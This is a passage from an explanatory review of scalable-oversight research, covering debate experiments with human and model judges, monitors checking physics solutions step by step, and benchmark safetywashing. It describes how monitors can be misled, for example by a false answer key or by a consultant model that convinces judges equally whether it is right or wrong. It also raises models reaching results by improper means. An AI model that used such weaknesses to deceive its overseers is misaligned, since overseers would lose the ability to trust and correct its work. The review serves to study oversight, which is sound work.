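The two small differences are not statistically significant, and the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

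Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarising it. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition would be a serious problem for the historian. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input, but the historian often has nothing to work through when a critic claims that a reagent attacks a different carbon atom.

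*Trust but Verify* (2026) tested a related method on 513 HLE questions. GPT-5.5 answered the questions and discussed its answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier. Overall, 45.6% of the answers were correct. When the exchange ended in an outcome the paper treats as high-confidence, 59.0% were correct, compared with 31.0% otherwise. The difference was largest in mathematics (76.7% and 27.6%) and much smaller in physics (33.3% and 18.8%). In engineering, high-confidence answers were correct less often than the others, though there were only 25 questions.

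The verifier's verdicts were informative, but anyone who relied on the high-confidence ones would have accepted an answer marked wrong 41% of the time. Some of those answers were probably right, since HLE's answer key contains errors. Gemini is also one of the strongest models, so it may have recognised some mistakes from its own knowledge, which the historian lacks, rather than from the discussion.

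### What human judges did

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor *Trust but Verify* used human judges on these questions. The experiments with human judges used questions from other sources.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten technologies that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft. They balanced the judges so that about half started with a false general belief, such as that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text that the judges lacked.

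Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate.

This is encouraging evidence that debate can help people when no text is hidden from them, but 57.6% is not much higher than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, so the final score has a margin of error of about ten points. Debate may mostly have corrected false beliefs that half the judges already held. The historian has no beliefs about most GPQA questions, so she may benefit less.

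Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler version with questions on law, medicine and Lojban. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Their final answers were 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. They did better on questions where the model's own answer was wrong, though this finding was exploratory. In the second study, giving participants a model-written list of points to research didn't help either.

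Language models are cheaper judges than people, but they may respond differently to debate. When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, while human judges reached 70.1%. Experiments with model judges can show which methods are worth trying on people, but their effect sizes probably won't apply to the historian.

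### Right answers from wrong arguments

An answer key can show whether the historian accepted the right answer, but not whether she accepted a sound argument for it. Yeadon and colleagues studied judgements of arguments in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

The study used physics questions from HLE that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 of them, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists reviewed 174 of the solutions, and a pair of language models reviewed all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as monitors. For each solution they read, they reported whether it contained an error and, if so, which step went wrong first.

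Each monitor reviewed the solutions once without the correct answer and once with it. The table gives the average share of solutions in which monitors reported an error. The first row is estimated from the overall results.

| Solution | Number | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, but a false step | 24 | 52% | 44% |
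| Right answer, no false step | 130 | 35% | 24% |

Knowing the correct answer made the monitors much better at rejecting solutions with wrong answers, which they could do by comparing the last line with the key. There was no sign that it helped them find false steps in solutions that reached the correct answer, though the drop from 52% to 44% could be chance. A program that only compared answers would have scored 89% on the overall measure, against 80% for the average monitor, without catching any of the faulty arguments that led to correct answers.

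The researchers then told monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Monitors reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and they also did worse than with no answer at all. In 177 cases, a monitor without the answer had identified exactly the first false step. When told that the wrong answer was right, it approved the same solution in 55% of those cases, compared with 1% when told the true answer. Strong monitors were just as easy to mislead. Claude Fable 5 went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

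False information of this kind can arise by accident from flawed reference answers, such as the 16 that Yeadon and colleagues found among 99 HLE physics questions. The team corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions in the main study before showing them to monitors. Otherwise, nearly one question in five would have come with a false answer labelled as true. An overseer can therefore lose an ability by seeing a flawed key.

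The study also gives some reassurance about scoring by answers alone. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, only two lacked a valid argument. In one, about how a mute changes a violin's resonance, the model argued from the amplitude when the question was about the frequency, and reached the right answer by luck. In the other 22 flawed solutions, the error was in a side remark or an abandoned attempt, or didn't affect the result. For ordinary mistakes, then, a right answer usually came with an adequate argument. That may not hold for a model that reaches an acceptable result by improper means, which is why researchers want overseers who can judge arguments.

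To score such judgements, researchers need a key for every step, which will be less reliable than a key for the final answers. The physicists and the reviewing models agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96% of cases, but on whether the solution contained an error in only 79%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one about half the time. The monitors, who worked without the answer, found the exact step in 26% of the flawed solutions. Real oversight also requires finding the weak point, which short questions don't test and which seems to be the harder part.

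### Whose score should improve?

A developer whose new model scores higher on GPQA might present this as progress in scalable oversight, since oversight researchers use the set. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warn against such claims. They combined scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, into one measure of general capability and tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

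Many safety benchmarks were found to correlate highly with a measure of general capability. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's replies suit its users, the correlation was 78.7%. A developer can raise such a score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. GPQA is an exam much like those in the capability measure. Models answer it without an overseer, so a higher score can't show that oversight improved. If anything, it shows that overseers have a more capable system to supervise.

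The judge's own score is the better measure, but if she copies the model, her score rises whenever the model improves. Kenton and colleagues observed something close to this when they let the consultant model choose which answer to defend. On the closed tasks, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge can therefore be accurate in that setting without being able to catch a mistake.

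People working with an AI don't reliably do better than the AI alone, either. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI.

To measure progress in oversight, researchers have to keep the model fixed, compare the historian with and without the method, and report separately how often she accepts right and wrong answers. Suppose that without debate she accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and that with debate she accepts 85% and 40%. If the model is right half the time, debate raises her accuracy from 55% to 72.5%. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time and she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, her accuracy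 is 83% without debate and 82.5% with it. The gain in accuracy has disappeared, although debate still lets her catch three times as many of the model's mistakes. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the stronger model to find out whether she still catches them when it argues for its own wrong answers.
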